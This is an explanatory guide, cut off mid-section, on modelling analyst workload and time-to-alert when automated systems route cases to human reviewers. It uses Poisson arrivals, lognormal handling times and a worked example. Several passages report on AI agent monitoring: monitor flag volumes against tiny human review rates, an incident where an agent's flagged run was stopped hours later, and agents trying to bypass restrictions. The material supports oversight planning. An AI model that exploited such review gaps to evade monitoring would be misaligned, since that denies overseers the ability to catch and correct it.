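# Simulating the workload of human oversight: route costs, analyst hours and time-to-alert under limited capacity

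## What a workload simulation of human oversight is for

Many organisations let automated systems make routine decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, block a card payment, remove a post, or let an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) run a command. Most also have people look at some cases, and a routing rule picks which ones. A workload simulation is a computer model of this process. It generates artificial cases, routes each one, has simulated staff work through them, and records the hours worked and how long each case waited.

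The model is needed because a routing rule does not specify staffing. A rule that sends every doubtful case to a reviewer protects nobody if the reviewers have no time to open the cases, even though the organisation has human oversight on paper. A case then waits until the harm has happened, expires (its deadline passes and a default outcome applies), or is cleared in seconds when it needed ten minutes of review.

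Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had the authority to override it but could not do so effectively, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Excessive workloads were one reason. Others were poor training, vague guidelines and managers who discouraged overrides, so extra staff alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

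### Four routes

Suppose a benefits office processes claims with an automated system. One claimant declares an income that matches the tax record, and the system pays the claim without human involvement. This is auto-handling, and staff see such a case later only if it is sampled for audit. Another claimant declares less income than her tax record shows, so the system passes her claim to a reviewer, who reads the payslips and decides it under the existing rules. This is human review. The EDPS gives a mismatch between recorded and declared income as one example of a case that a welfare system should hand to a person.

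A third claimant earns part of his living from tips paid through an app, and the office's rules do not settle whether tips count. A reviewer could only guess, so the case goes to policy review, where staff decide what the rule should be. Their decision will apply to every similar claim, so one slow policy review can delay a whole group of ordinary claims. Then forty claims with the same bank account arrive in a week. These go to investigation, where an analyst gathers more evidence to find out whether the cause is fraud or something else, such as a software fault that filled in the wrong field.

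The same routes apply to a company that runs AI agents. Ordinary file edits are approved automatically, a reviewer allows or refuses suspicious commands, policy staff decide whether agents may do something nobody has ruled on yet, and an analyst investigates signs that an agent tried to bypass its restrictions.

### Capacity, utilisation, backlog and time-to-alert

Capacity is the number of productive analyst hours in a period, after breaks, meetings and training. If five people work eight-hour shifts and each loses two hours to other things, they supply 30 hours of capacity. Utilisation is the hours of work arriving divided by the hours of capacity, so 27 hours of arriving work would put this team at 90%. If 33 hours arrive, utilisation is 110%, the day is an overrun day, and at least three hours of work carry over to the next morning as backlog. Work is measured in handling time, which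 is the time a person spends working on a case. The time a case spends waiting uses no analyst hours, though the delay may seriously harm someone else.

Time-to-alert is the time from when a problem arises to when a reviewer who has recognised it tells someone able to act. The count continues if a reviewer opens the case but misses the problem. If the system wrongly approves a claim automatically, the count continues until an audit or a complaint reveals the error, which may never happen. The EDPS likewise criticises sampling in general because staff review decisions that have already taken effect. An average summarises these times poorly because the slowest cases often cause the harm, so it is also useful to report the time within which 95% or 99% of alerts arrive.

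Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a related measure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They want AI developers to report their "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three lags: from an agent's action to the automated monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Time-to-alert ends before the remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, which Pistillo and colleagues use as an illustration, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The alert came somewhere between minute 18 and the shutdown. Waiting for a reviewer was the shortest of the three lags, so a second reviewer could have saved at most three minutes there, and a model that covered only the queue would have missed nearly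 all of the delay.

### The scale at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now run large numbers of agents internally, and people may review only a tiny fraction of those agents' work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has about 30,000 agents running at any one time. Drawing on two Anthropic documents, Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agent sessions) a week and that people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most about 0.0001% of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents'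 sessions were escalated for human review.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's risk report, describes a second automated stage that removes false positives and selects the 50 or so transcripts that researchers read each week. The other 99,950 alarms are therefore screened automatically rather than ignored. Fifty may be enough if that stage works well, but this is hard to judge because Anthropic, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps.

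The workload depends partly on how much activity the developer chooses to monitor. According to the commentary on the risk report, one monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Raising the lower rate would produce more flags even if the agents' behavior stayed the same. Anthropic has widened its coverage to most other forms of internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. How much of the extra work reaches a person depends on how the flags are filtered first.

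Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags, all needing human review, at a company whose staff review 50 a week. The backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. They concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not by enough. But 50 is the number of reviews staff complete, which may differ from the number they could complete. The researchers who read the transcripts might manage 200 a week or might already be struggling with 50, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many hours they have and how long each transcript takes. The 100 weeks could also be an underestimate, because if staff can't review more than 50 a week and ordinary flags already take up all of that capacity, the backlog would never clear.

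### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as tools for deciding welfare eligibility and creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as welfare and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

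Article 14 requires a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, the Article doesn't specify the number of reviewers, the review time per case or the maximum wait.

The EDPS offers practical advice and states that it is not interpreting the law. It comes closer to addressing workload, since it tells organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and notes that the right amount depends on the task. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The EDPS wants auditors to check whether operators have enough time to intervene and whether alerts are wearing them out. When someone misses a critical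 alert, it wants the organisation to ask why it allowed "an unmanaged alert burden". But it gives no review times in minutes and no staffing ratio either, and it says that clear, standard measures of oversight performance have yet to be developed.

Several of its recommendations would also add to the load. One is to have a second person check critical decisions, which can nearly double the human minutes spent on each. Another is to insert fictional threats, as is done at airport X-ray machines to keep screeners alert, and each of these is one more item to handle. These may well be good ideas, but an organisation that adopts them without adding hours will have less time for its other cases.

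The law requires people who are able to intervene, and the regulator asks that they have enough time, but each organisation has to work out how much time is enough in its own operation.

### Spreadsheet, formula or simulation

The simplest tool is a spreadsheet of average hours. It multiplies the daily cases on each route by the average handling time, adds the results, and compares the total with capacity. This shows whether the staff could do the work on average. If the work takes 60 hours a day and the team has 40, the plan fails and no more sophisticated model is needed.

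Averages don't show the order in which work arrives. Suppose a team can do 40 hours of work a day and receives 30 hours one day and 50 the next, in a repeating pattern. Average utilisation is 100%, so capacity appears to match the work. Yet ten hours of work are left over every second evening, because the team cannot save the quiet day's ten idle hours for the busy day. One of the cases left overnight could be an account that a thief is emptying, and the average would not show that delay.

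A queueing formula deals with part of this. Long familiar in call centres, it calculates the typical wait from the average arrival rate, the average handling time and the number of reviewers. It takes seconds to use and suits questions such as "how much shorter would the wait be with a sixth reviewer?" The basic versions assume that cases arrive at random around a steady rate, that the same number of people are always on duty, and that staff can keep up. If work arrives faster than people can finish it, the backlog keeps growing and there is no long-run average wait to calculate.

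An event-by-event simulation does not require steady conditions. The program keeps a clock and a list of upcoming events, such as a case arriving, a reviewer finishing, a shift ending or a deadline passing. It jumps to each event in turn and updates the queues. Each complete run, called a replication, uses its own random numbers and produces one possible history of the operation. An analyst can use hundreds of replications to estimate how often the team exceeds its hours, how long the slowest 5% of alerts take, how many cases expire unseen, and what changes if investigations go to the front of the queue.

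The 5,000-flag incident shows the limits of each tool. A spreadsheet can divide 5,000 flags by 50 a week to give the date when the last flag is done. The basic queueing formula doesn't apply, because it assumes a steady state and this is a sudden surge. The company most needs to know when somebody will reach the flag that matters. If there is one such flag and staff take the pile in random order, there is an even chance that it is still waiting after 50 weeks and a one in twenty chance after 95. Those odds can be worked out on paper, but not once the company brings in extra reviewers in week two, sorts the pile by severity with an imperfect sorter, and lets the agents go on producing new flags. A simulation can include all of that, provided someone can supply believable numbers for it.

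A simulation needs more inputs than the other two tools, and mistakes can go unnoticed in more places. A team that uses 40% of its hours, has no large surges in work and faces no tight deadlines probably needs only the spreadsheet.

### The worked example

The calculations that follow use one invented operation, which receives 1,000 cases a day and routes them like this:

| Route | Cases a day (invented) | Share of all cases |
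| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-handling | 850 | 85% |
| Human review | 110 | 11% |
| Policy review | 25 | 2.5% |
| Investigation | 15 | 1.5% |

These are round figures that make the arithmetic easy to follow. They don't come from a real organisation, and they aren't a recommended split. The cases could be claims, payments or an AI agent's actions. People decide 150 cases a day, or 15%, a far larger share than at the AI companies.

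Case counts alone do not show which route takes the most analyst hours. If an investigation takes more than about seven times as long as a human review, the 15 investigations use more hours than the 110 reviews. The number of human reviews is also sensitive to the routing rule. If the operation makes its system slightly more cautious and moves ten cases a day, 1% of the total, from auto-handling to human review, auto-handling barely changes but the reviewers' queue grows by 9%.

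## Setting the time cost of each route

We need a handling time for each route to convert the invented operation's case counts into hours. This includes auto-handling, because staff audit a sample of the cases the system decides alone. Suppose they audit 2% of the 850 auto-handled cases, or 17 a day.

| Work | Cases people handle a day (invented) | Minutes each (invented) | Minutes a day | Share of hours |
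| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of auto-handled cases | 17 | 5 | 85 | 2% |
| Human review | 110 | 8 | 880 | 25% |
| Policy review | 25 | 30 | 750 | 21% |
| Investigation | 15 | 120 | 1,800 | 51% |
| Total | 167 | | 3,515 | |

The total is 3,515 minutes (58.6 hours) a day. Investigations make up 1.5% of all cases and take 51% of the hours. Route cost is the average work per case across every case on the route, so it is 0.1 minutes (six seconds) for auto-handling, and doubling the audit rate would double it. For the other three routes, route cost equals handling time for now, because the table includes no rework.

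A percentage error in one handling time can matter more than the same percentage error in another. If investigations take 150 minutes instead of the planned 120, an increase of 25%, the operation needs another 7.5 hours a day. If human reviews also take 25% longer, 10 minutes instead of 8, it needs another 3.7 hours a day. Investigations therefore deserve the most careful measurement, although they are the rarest cases and the hardest to time.

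### System logs

Case-handling software usually records when a reviewer opens a case and when she closes it. The difference is an easy estimate of handling time for every case. But a reviewer who opens a claim at 11:55, goes to lunch and closes it at 13:00 appears to have worked on it for 65 minutes. The usual remedy is to stop counting time when she hasn't clicked or typed for a while, but this undercounts reading, which involves long stretches without clicks.

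Estimates of working time from software logs depend on how long a gap in activity must be before it counts as inactivity. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that used such logs to see how clinicians work. One vendor's software treated any gap of more than five seconds as inactivity, while some researchers allowed gaps of up to five minutes. If a reviewer spends eight minutes on a claim, including four 90-second pauses to read, the five-minute cut-off gives a working time of eight minutes and the five-second cut-off gives two. Seventeen of the studies warned that their measures might undercount work, six warned of overcounting, and only eight reported checking a measure against another source.

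It helps to recalculate the average with several cut-offs. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* tested every whole-minute cut-off from five to ten minutes and found that its estimates held up. It did not report a test of cut-offs measured in seconds, which start to exclude silent reading. If a team's average changes a lot with the cut-off, someone needs to watch the work.

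Logs can also contain cases that nobody really handled. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown et al., 2005) found that 7% of calls in the first ten months of 1999 lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and the figure fell to 2% after the centre dealt with the problem. The equivalent in oversight is a run of two-second approvals, which should be checked to see whether the cases were obvious before their times go into an average.

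### Timed observation

An observer can time an analyst reading silently, phoning a claimant or asking a colleague a question. But observation is expensive, so samples are small, and people may behave differently when watched.

A timing study needs a rule for interruptions before it starts. *Time is of the essence* (Leafloor, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which one student shadowed 20 hospital doctors in training and recorded every task on a mobile device. When something interrupted a doctor, the student left the first task's timer running, because the researchers wanted to know whether the doctor went back and finished. The recorded tasks add up to 516 hours, but they took place in 366 hours of real time. A planner who used the recorded times as handling times would overstate the work by 41%. The paper's figures on interruptions can't be used to correct this afterwards. It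 reports 968 interruptions averaging 93.5 seconds, which comes to about 25 hours, but it also gives their total as 96 hours, and neither figure matches the 150 excess hours.

It is safer to pause the timer during interruptions. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* defines interpretation time as total time minus the time spent on the interruption, which is the definition a workload model needs. If a radiologist takes a phone call and then starts reading the scan again from the beginning, the time for that scan includes the second reading but not the call.

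Direct observation also misses work done after the observer leaves. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* combined in-person observation of doctors with software logs of the work they did up to 48 hours after a shift. Investigations need to be measured the same way, because an analyst may spend an hour on a case on Monday, wait for a bank to reply, and write it up on Thursday.

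Logs and observation work best together. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared the two across 101 clinic visits. The logs held all the software time points the study needed, while observers caught the physician's log-in at only 76 visits. A review team could have an observer time 50 cases and compare the total with the log's. If the observer records 400 minutes and the log shows 320, the team can multiply the log's average by 1.25 as a reasonable correction for the cases nobody watched.

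### Expert estimates and assumed timings

A new route has no logs and nobody to observe, so the planner has to ask experienced staff how long a case will take. Their answers are likely to be too low, because people frequently underestimate how long an activity will take (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, *Time Predictions*, 2018).

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a set of realistic financial tasks for testing AI, compares expert time estimates with the time analysts actually took. The estimates ranged from 8 to 16 hours per task and averaged 12.5. The analysts took between 6.5 and 35 hours, and more than 18 on average. The estimates came from a finance professional who pictured an efficient run through familiar work, and they left out the extra effort of following someone else's instructions and preparing presentations. A planner would have had to raise them by about 44% to reach the real average. They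 also missed most of the variation between tasks, since the slowest took more than five times as long as the fastest.

Estimates can still show which cases take longer. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, timed experienced programmers on 246 tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they expected AI tools to make them 24% faster, and with early-2025 tools they took 19% longer. A follow-up later that year suggested that AI sped up the programmers who returned, but only nine did. Staff estimates of how much time a new tool will save therefore need checking against at least a few timed cases.

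A planner should ask how long the review takes, since the length of the original task may be no guide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants estimated how long a task would take them to do themselves, and then reviewed an AI agent's work on it. Their estimates had almost no relationship to their review times (a rank correlation of −0.17).

Some published time savings come entirely from assumed timings. Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CLAIRE*, tested a system that fills in healthcare forms and gives staff a draft to check. They assumed that someone working by hand needs 45 seconds to open a case and 18 seconds for each field, while someone checking the draft needs 20 seconds to open it and 4 seconds for each field. They also allowed for corrections, rework and cases the system could not complete. Applying these timings to 6,000 simulated forms produced average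 savings of 149.7 to 165.5 seconds a case.

Keerthana and Gupta label the savings as scenario estimates, "not observed staff times", and want measured times to replace them. Much of the result comes from the gap between 18 and 4 seconds a field, or 112 seconds on an eight-field form. If a careful check takes 10 seconds a field rather than 4, that gap shrinks by 48 seconds. The paper's percentages imply that filling in an average form by hand takes about four minutes. An industry report that Keerthana and Gupta cite gives 24 minutes for manually requesting an insurer's approval, one of their five form types. The two figures probably cover different amounts of work, so subtracting CLAIRE's 150 seconds from a real 24-minute job would probably be misleading.

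The 5, 8, 30 and 120 minutes in the worked example are assumptions of the same kind.

### Why a mean is not enough

Staffing calculations need the ordinary mean, which is total minutes divided by the number of cases. The median, or middle case, is usually lower because a few long cases pull the mean up. In the call centre that Brown and colleagues studied, the median call lasted 124 seconds and the mean was 201. A manager who multiplied the number of calls by the median would have planned for only 62% of the work.

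Even a percentage change in task time depends on how the times are averaged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's programming trial and showed that the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The 19% comes from comparing the logarithms of the times, so a doubling counts equally for a short task and a long one. The 24% comes from comparing hours, which a staffing plan has to supply, and gives long tasks more weight. Both figures are uncertain because the trial had only 16 programmers. The 95% interval around the 19% runs from about 2% to 39%.

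The mean handling time is enough to calculate the average workload, but a simulation also has to give each artificial case its own handling time. If every investigation took exactly 120 minutes, the model would never produce an eight-hour investigation that occupies an analyst all day. It would also understate waiting times, because variation in handling times lengthens queues even when the mean stays the same.

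The coefficient of variation (CV) measures this spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a CV of 0 means every case takes the same time. The call centre's standard deviation was 248 seconds, which gives a CV of 1.23.

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for the shape. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. It can't be negative, most values are fairly low, and a long tail stretches to the right. The mean and the CV are enough to specify it:

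σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2

median = mean / √(1 + CV²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. To generate a handling time, the program draws a value from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation and takes its exponential. With the call centre's figures, the last formula gives a median of 127 seconds, close to the actual 124.

Brown and colleagues found that the lognormal fitted their calls very well, although a strict statistical test detected a small departure from it. Gualandi and Toscani (2018), in *Call center service times are lognormal. A Fokker–Planck description*, report a similar fit for around half a million calls taken in a month at another centre. They suggest that workers aim for a time limit, speed up after a call that overran it and slow down after a short one, while random variation changes the length of each call by a percentage.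 They show mathematically that this behaviour would produce a lognormal. This explanation is plausible, but other processes could produce the same shape.

This evidence comes from phone calls, where a customer is waiting on the line. Investigation times may vary more, so a team should plot the logarithms of its own times separately for each route and check whether they look roughly bell-shaped. In Brown and colleagues' data, calls about using the internet service averaged 401 seconds and calls from potential customers averaged 115, so a single average would be badly wrong if the mix of calls changed. The timing sample should also cover the whole day, because the average length of ordinary calls rose and fell with the hour.

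The worked example uses a CV of 1 for every route. The median human review then takes 5.7 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than 22 minutes. The median investigation takes 85 minutes, but one in twenty takes more than 5.6 hours and one in a hundred takes nearly ten. With 15 investigations a day, at least one will take more than 5.6 hours on about half of days.

The spread also determines how many cases a team must time. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. With a CV of 1, timing 30 investigations gives an average with a margin of error of roughly 43 minutes either way, or about 11 hours of workload a day. Getting within 10% takes about 384 investigations, which is all the operation handles in 26 days. Dropping the slowest cases as outliers would make the average look more precise, but it would also remove some of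 the work the team most needs to plan for.

### Share of cases and share of labour

A manager who hears that a system handles 80% of cases might expect to keep 20% of the human work. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, explains why the remaining work can be much larger. The paper concerns the checks that companies make before they buy or launch software, but its labour account applies to other routing schemes:

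human hours = cases × [q × exception time + (1 − q) × ordinary review time + rework time] + fixed upkeep

In this formula, q is the share of cases that go to people for full handling, and exception time is the average time those cases take. Ordinary review is the remaining human work on the other cases, such as signatures and sampled audits. Rework is the time spent correcting mistakes, averaged over every case. Upkeep is recurring work such as maintaining policies and software connections. In the worked example, q is 15%, exceptions average 22.9 minutes, ordinary review averages 0.1 minutes, and the other two terms are zero. That gives 3,515 minutes again.

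Suppose that 20% of cases go to people, and that before automation these cases took twice the average time. They accounted for 40% of the original hours. If they now take 50% longer, perhaps because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the system did, they require 60% of the original hours. Canale proves that, before any slowdown, the share of hours kept is at least the share of cases kept if longer cases are at least as likely as shorter ones to go to people. Most sensible routing rules send harder cases to people, so the share of hours is normally larger.

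The invented operation shows the same effect. If a person needed four minutes for each of the 850 cases that the system now decides, doing everything by hand would take 6,830 minutes a day, and the 150 cases that still go to people would account for half of that. Automating 85% of the cases therefore saves slightly less than half of the work once audits are included.

Before launch, an organisation can estimate the share of hours kept by running its proposed rule over old cases with recorded times. It can't learn the new exception time that way, because reviewers haven't yet worked with the system. In one of Canale's synthetic examples, a review function that starts with 140 full-time staff ends up needing anywhere from 44 to 169 for the same split of cases, depending on exception effort, ordinary review, rework and upkeep. These figures are calculated from chosen assumptions rather than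 any company's hours.

Upkeep matters most on routes with few cases. In another synthetic example, five reviews a month take 24 hours each by hand, for a total of 120 hours. After automation, they take 174 hours, including 66 hours of upkeep. With 95 reviews a month and the same upkeep, automation reduces human work by 7%. A simulation should therefore model upkeep as a fixed number of hours per week. If it added upkeep to each case instead, total upkeep would wrongly fall when fewer cases arrived.

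### Costs that are easy to leave out

The figure of 58.6 hours is based on each case staying on one route. If ten of the 25 policy reviews instead start with a reviewer, who spends eight minutes on each before realising that the rules don't cover it, they add 80 minutes a day. An estimate can leave these minutes out, or it can count them twice if the log lists all 38 minutes of a case under policy review and the first eight under human review as well. Staff can avoid both mistakes by recording each visit to a route separately under the same case number, so that each minute belongs to one visit. Canale applies the same principle to resubmitted cases, which can count as new visits or as rework on the old ones, but not both.

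Second opinions also need their own entry. If a colleague repeats one review in ten, that adds 88 minutes of work a day. A second analyst who spent an hour on every investigation would add 15 hours, so a rule that sounds modest can add many hours when it applies to the slowest route.

Policy review can reduce later work. Suppose that an unsettled question about tips sends two claims a day to reviewers, at eight minutes each. A 30-minute policy decision that lets the system handle such claims would save more time than it took within two working days. The model should show this saving as fewer human reviews. If the planner also subtracts it from the time set for policy review, the model counts it twice. The saving starts only after someone has added the new rule to the system, and that work counts as upkeep.

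It is harder to decide where to count supervision. A team leader who spends two hours a day assigning cases and coaching reviewers adds 120 minutes of fixed work, if her hours are part of the team's capacity. The reviewers' time in coaching should not be added, because capacity already excludes meetings and training. Including her two hours, the ten policy cases that start with a reviewer, and second opinions on one review in ten would raise the invented operation's workload to 63.4 hours a day, 8% more than the table shows.

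## Generating synthetic arrivals

The invented operation has 58.6 hours of daily work if exactly 1,000 cases arrive each day and the split between routes never changes. In practice, both vary from day to day. A simulation has to generate an arrival time and a route for every case, and its busy days should be about as busy and as frequent as the ones the staff will face.

### The Poisson process

The usual starting point is the Poisson process, which describes events that happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. It assumes that the number of arrivals in one period has no bearing on the number in any other, and that cases arrive one at a time. If the rate is λ cases an hour, the chance of exactly n arrivals in t hours is

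P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

In a Poisson process with an average of λ arrivals per hour, the number of arrivals in t hours has a mean and variance of λt. An operation that averages 1,000 cases a day therefore has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32 cases, and receives between 938 and 1,062 cases on 95% of days. The gaps between arrivals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ hours. To generate a gap, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(u)/λ.

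*Modeling and forecasting call center arrivals* (Ibrahim, Ye and colleagues, 2015) explains that the Poisson model suits telephone calls because many customers could call and each has a very small chance of doing so, independently of the rest. The model suits benefit claims from a city's residents for similar reasons, but it doesn't suit an AI agent's commands, because an agent that has just issued one command will probably issue another within seconds. A planner can instead treat the agent's sessions as the Poisson arrivals and give each session its own run of commands. With an average of 100 sessions a day and ten commands per session, the mean is still 1,000 commands a day, but the standard deviation is 100 instead of 32.

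Real calls look like a Poisson process over a few minutes. Brown and colleagues divided the working day at a bank's call centre into six-minute blocks and tested whether calls were spread uniformly at random within each block. They found no departure from the model in samples of a few hundred calls, and one too small to matter in a sample of about 48,000. The model fails badly over whole days, as the data on busy days will show.

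### Splitting arrivals between routes

Suppose cases arrive as a Poisson process and the program picks each case's route independently, with an 11% chance of human review, a 1.5% chance of investigation and so on. Each route then receives a Poisson stream independent of the others. Human review averages 110 cases a day with a standard deviation of 10.5, and investigation averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3.9.

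The independence is surprising, because a day with many reviews seems likely to be a busy day all round. The algebra for two routes shows why this doesn't follow. If λ is now the mean number of cases a day and p is the chance that a case takes the first route, the chance of a cases on the first route and b on the second is

[e^(−λ) λ^(a+b) / (a+b)!] × [(a+b)! / (a! b!)] p^a (1−p)^b

The first bracket is the chance of a+b arrivals in total, and the rest is the chance that they split this way. The (a+b)! terms cancel, which leaves two separate Poisson formulas multiplied together:

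[e^(−λp) (λp)^a / a!] × [e^(−λ(1−p)) (λ(1−p))^b / b!]

The planner can therefore generate one stream and assign each case a route, or generate four separate streams, and the results will be statistically equivalent.

This assumption fails when one cause sends many cases down the same route. If investigations arrive in groups of five, with three groups on an average day, the mean is still 15, but the standard deviation rises from 3.9 to 8.7. The assumption also fails when something makes the whole operation busy, because all the routes then fill up together. Ibrahim, Ye and colleagues compared two queues at a Canadian company, one for mainly English-speaking customers in Ontario and one for mainly French-speaking customers in Quebec. Both sets of customers called about similar things, and on Wednesday mornings the two queues' call counts for the same half-hour had correlations between 0.62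 and 0.75. Independent splitting would have given correlations near zero. A simulation that assumed independence would rarely show both teams overloaded at once, so it would overrate a plan in which each team helps the other.

### Rates that change with the hour and weekday

The French call centre in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) opened from 7:30 to 18:30 and had two peaks a day. Ibrahim, L’Ecuyer and colleagues (2012) report in *On the Modeling and Forecasting of Call Center Arrivals* that calls to many business call centres peak just before and just after lunch, while police and ambulance calls rise late at night at weekends. Daily patterns can also differ between kinds of work within one organisation. At the bank that Brown and colleagues studied, calls about the internet service peaked after 10 pm, partly because phone charges fell at that hour.

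Suppose the invented operation receives its cases over ten hours from 08:00, with hourly averages of 80, 120, 150, 120, 80, 100, 120, 100, 80 and 50. Mondays are 20% busier than this and other weekdays 5% quieter. The highest rate of the week is then 180 cases an hour, on Mondays between 10:00 and 11:00. Lewis and Shedler (1979), in *Simulation of nonhomogeneous poisson processes by thinning*, devised a simple way to generate arrivals from a changing rate like this one. The program produces too many candidates and deletes some of them:

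1. Set the clock to opening time and the peak rate M to 180 an hour.
2. Draw a random gap, −ln(u)/M, and move the clock forward by that amount. The gaps average 20 seconds.
3. Look up the current rate, λ(t), for that hour and weekday.
4. Draw a second random number between 0 and 1. If it is below λ(t)/M, record an arrival. Otherwise discard the candidate.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop at closing time.

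On a Tuesday between 10:00 and 11:00, the current rate is 142.5 an hour, so the program keeps 79% of candidates. In Tuesday's last hour it keeps 26%. Over the whole day it generates about 1,800 candidates and keeps about 950. M must be at least as high as every rate in the week. If Monday's peak were 200 an hour, the program would keep every candidate at the peak and still produce 20 cases an hour too few.

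Drawing each gap from the rate at the last arrival is a shortcut that miscounts arrivals just after the rate changes. Pearson's *Nonstationary Poisson Processes* (2006), a set of teaching slides, tests it on a rate that doubles from 1 to 2 and later drops back. Over 10,000 runs, the shortcut produced too few arrivals after the increase and too many after the decrease, because a gap drawn at the old rate extends into the new period. At 100 cases an hour, the lag lasts less than a minute. But investigations arrive about 40 minutes apart, so a planner who generated them separately with the shortcut could miss much of a short peak.

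Thinning is exact and takes only a few lines of code. The free R package *nhppp*, available on CRAN, implements thinning and two other exact methods.

### Busy days and quiet days

A Poisson process produces days that are too much alike, even with the right rate for every hour and weekday. The variance of its counts equals the mean, whereas Ibrahim, L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that the variance of call counts is typically much larger, sometimes five or more times the mean.

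One remedy is to multiply each day's rates by a random "busyness factor", W, which averages 1. If W is 1.2 on a particular day, every hour of that day is 20% busier than usual. The variance of the daily count becomes

variance = mean + mean² × Var(W)

With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for W, this gives 1,000 + 1,000,000 × 0.04 = 41,000. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 32 to about 202. A day with 1,200 cases would practically never happen under the plain Poisson model, but with the busyness factor it happens about one day in six. The extra variation has less effect on small routes, where ordinary Poisson variation is already large compared with the mean:

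| Route | Mean cases a day (invented) | Standard deviation, Poisson only | Standard deviation with the daily factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-handling | 850 | 29.2 | 172.5 |
| Human review | 110 | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| Policy review | 25 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Investigation | 15 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 31.6 | 202.5 |

The shared factor also raises the correlation between the daily numbers of reviews and investigations from zero, under independent splitting, to 0.55. Planners who leave out excess variation underestimate both waiting times and how often the work exceeds the hours available.

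The standard deviation of 0.2 for the daily factor is an assumption, but a rough calculation from Brown and colleagues' published estimates puts it a little under 0.2, or about 0.13 for a planner who already knows yesterday's volume. They also rejected a model in which time of day, weekday and type of customer fully determined the arrival rate. Their estimates come from ordinary weekdays at one small call centre, after they had removed obvious outliers.

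Yesterday's volume helps because busy days tend to follow each other. In the Canadian company's data, Thursday's and Friday's call counts had a correlation of 0.80, and Monday's and Tuesday's 0.48. A simulation that draws a fresh factor each morning gives the team too many chances to recover, because an ordinary or quiet day will usually follow a bad one. To make busy days cluster, the program can carry a hidden value x from day to day:

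x today = ρ × (x yesterday) + √(1 − ρ²) × z

W = exp(σx − σ²/2)

Here z is drawn each day from a standard normal distribution, ρ sets how strongly one day resembles the next, and σ is 0.198, which gives the factor a standard deviation of 0.2. When ρ is 0.7, a day that is 20% busier than usual is followed, on average, by one that is about 14% busier than usual.

A team can estimate the variance of its own factor, Var(W), from its logs. For days that should have the same expected volume, such as Tuesdays outside holiday periods, Var(W) is roughly (v − m) / m², where m and v are the mean and variance of the daily counts. If Tuesdays average 1,000 cases with a standard deviation of 150, the factor's standard deviation is √0.0215, or about 0.15. Mixing weekdays would inflate the estimate. In the invented operation, the difference between Mondays and other days would look like a random factor with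 a standard deviation of 0.1, even if every day were predictable.

A single factor for the whole day is still too crude. Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2014), in *Scaling and Modeling of Call Center Arrivals*, counted calls to a large US bank in ten-minute periods over 21 working days. They found that the variance grew in proportion to the mean raised to the power 1.63. The power would be 1 for a Poisson process, and it would approach 2 at high volumes if a daily factor caused all the variance beyond Poisson. They call their estimate heuristic, and it depends on the length of the period. But it suggests that a factor borrowed from a smaller operation may vary too much for a larger one. If the same power applied between operations, a standard deviation of 20% of the mean would fall to about 13% at ten times the volume.

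Some busy days are predictable. If the benefits office sends 20,000 claimants a letter on the first of the month, the extra cases belong in the rate for the following days, not in the random factor.

### Bursts

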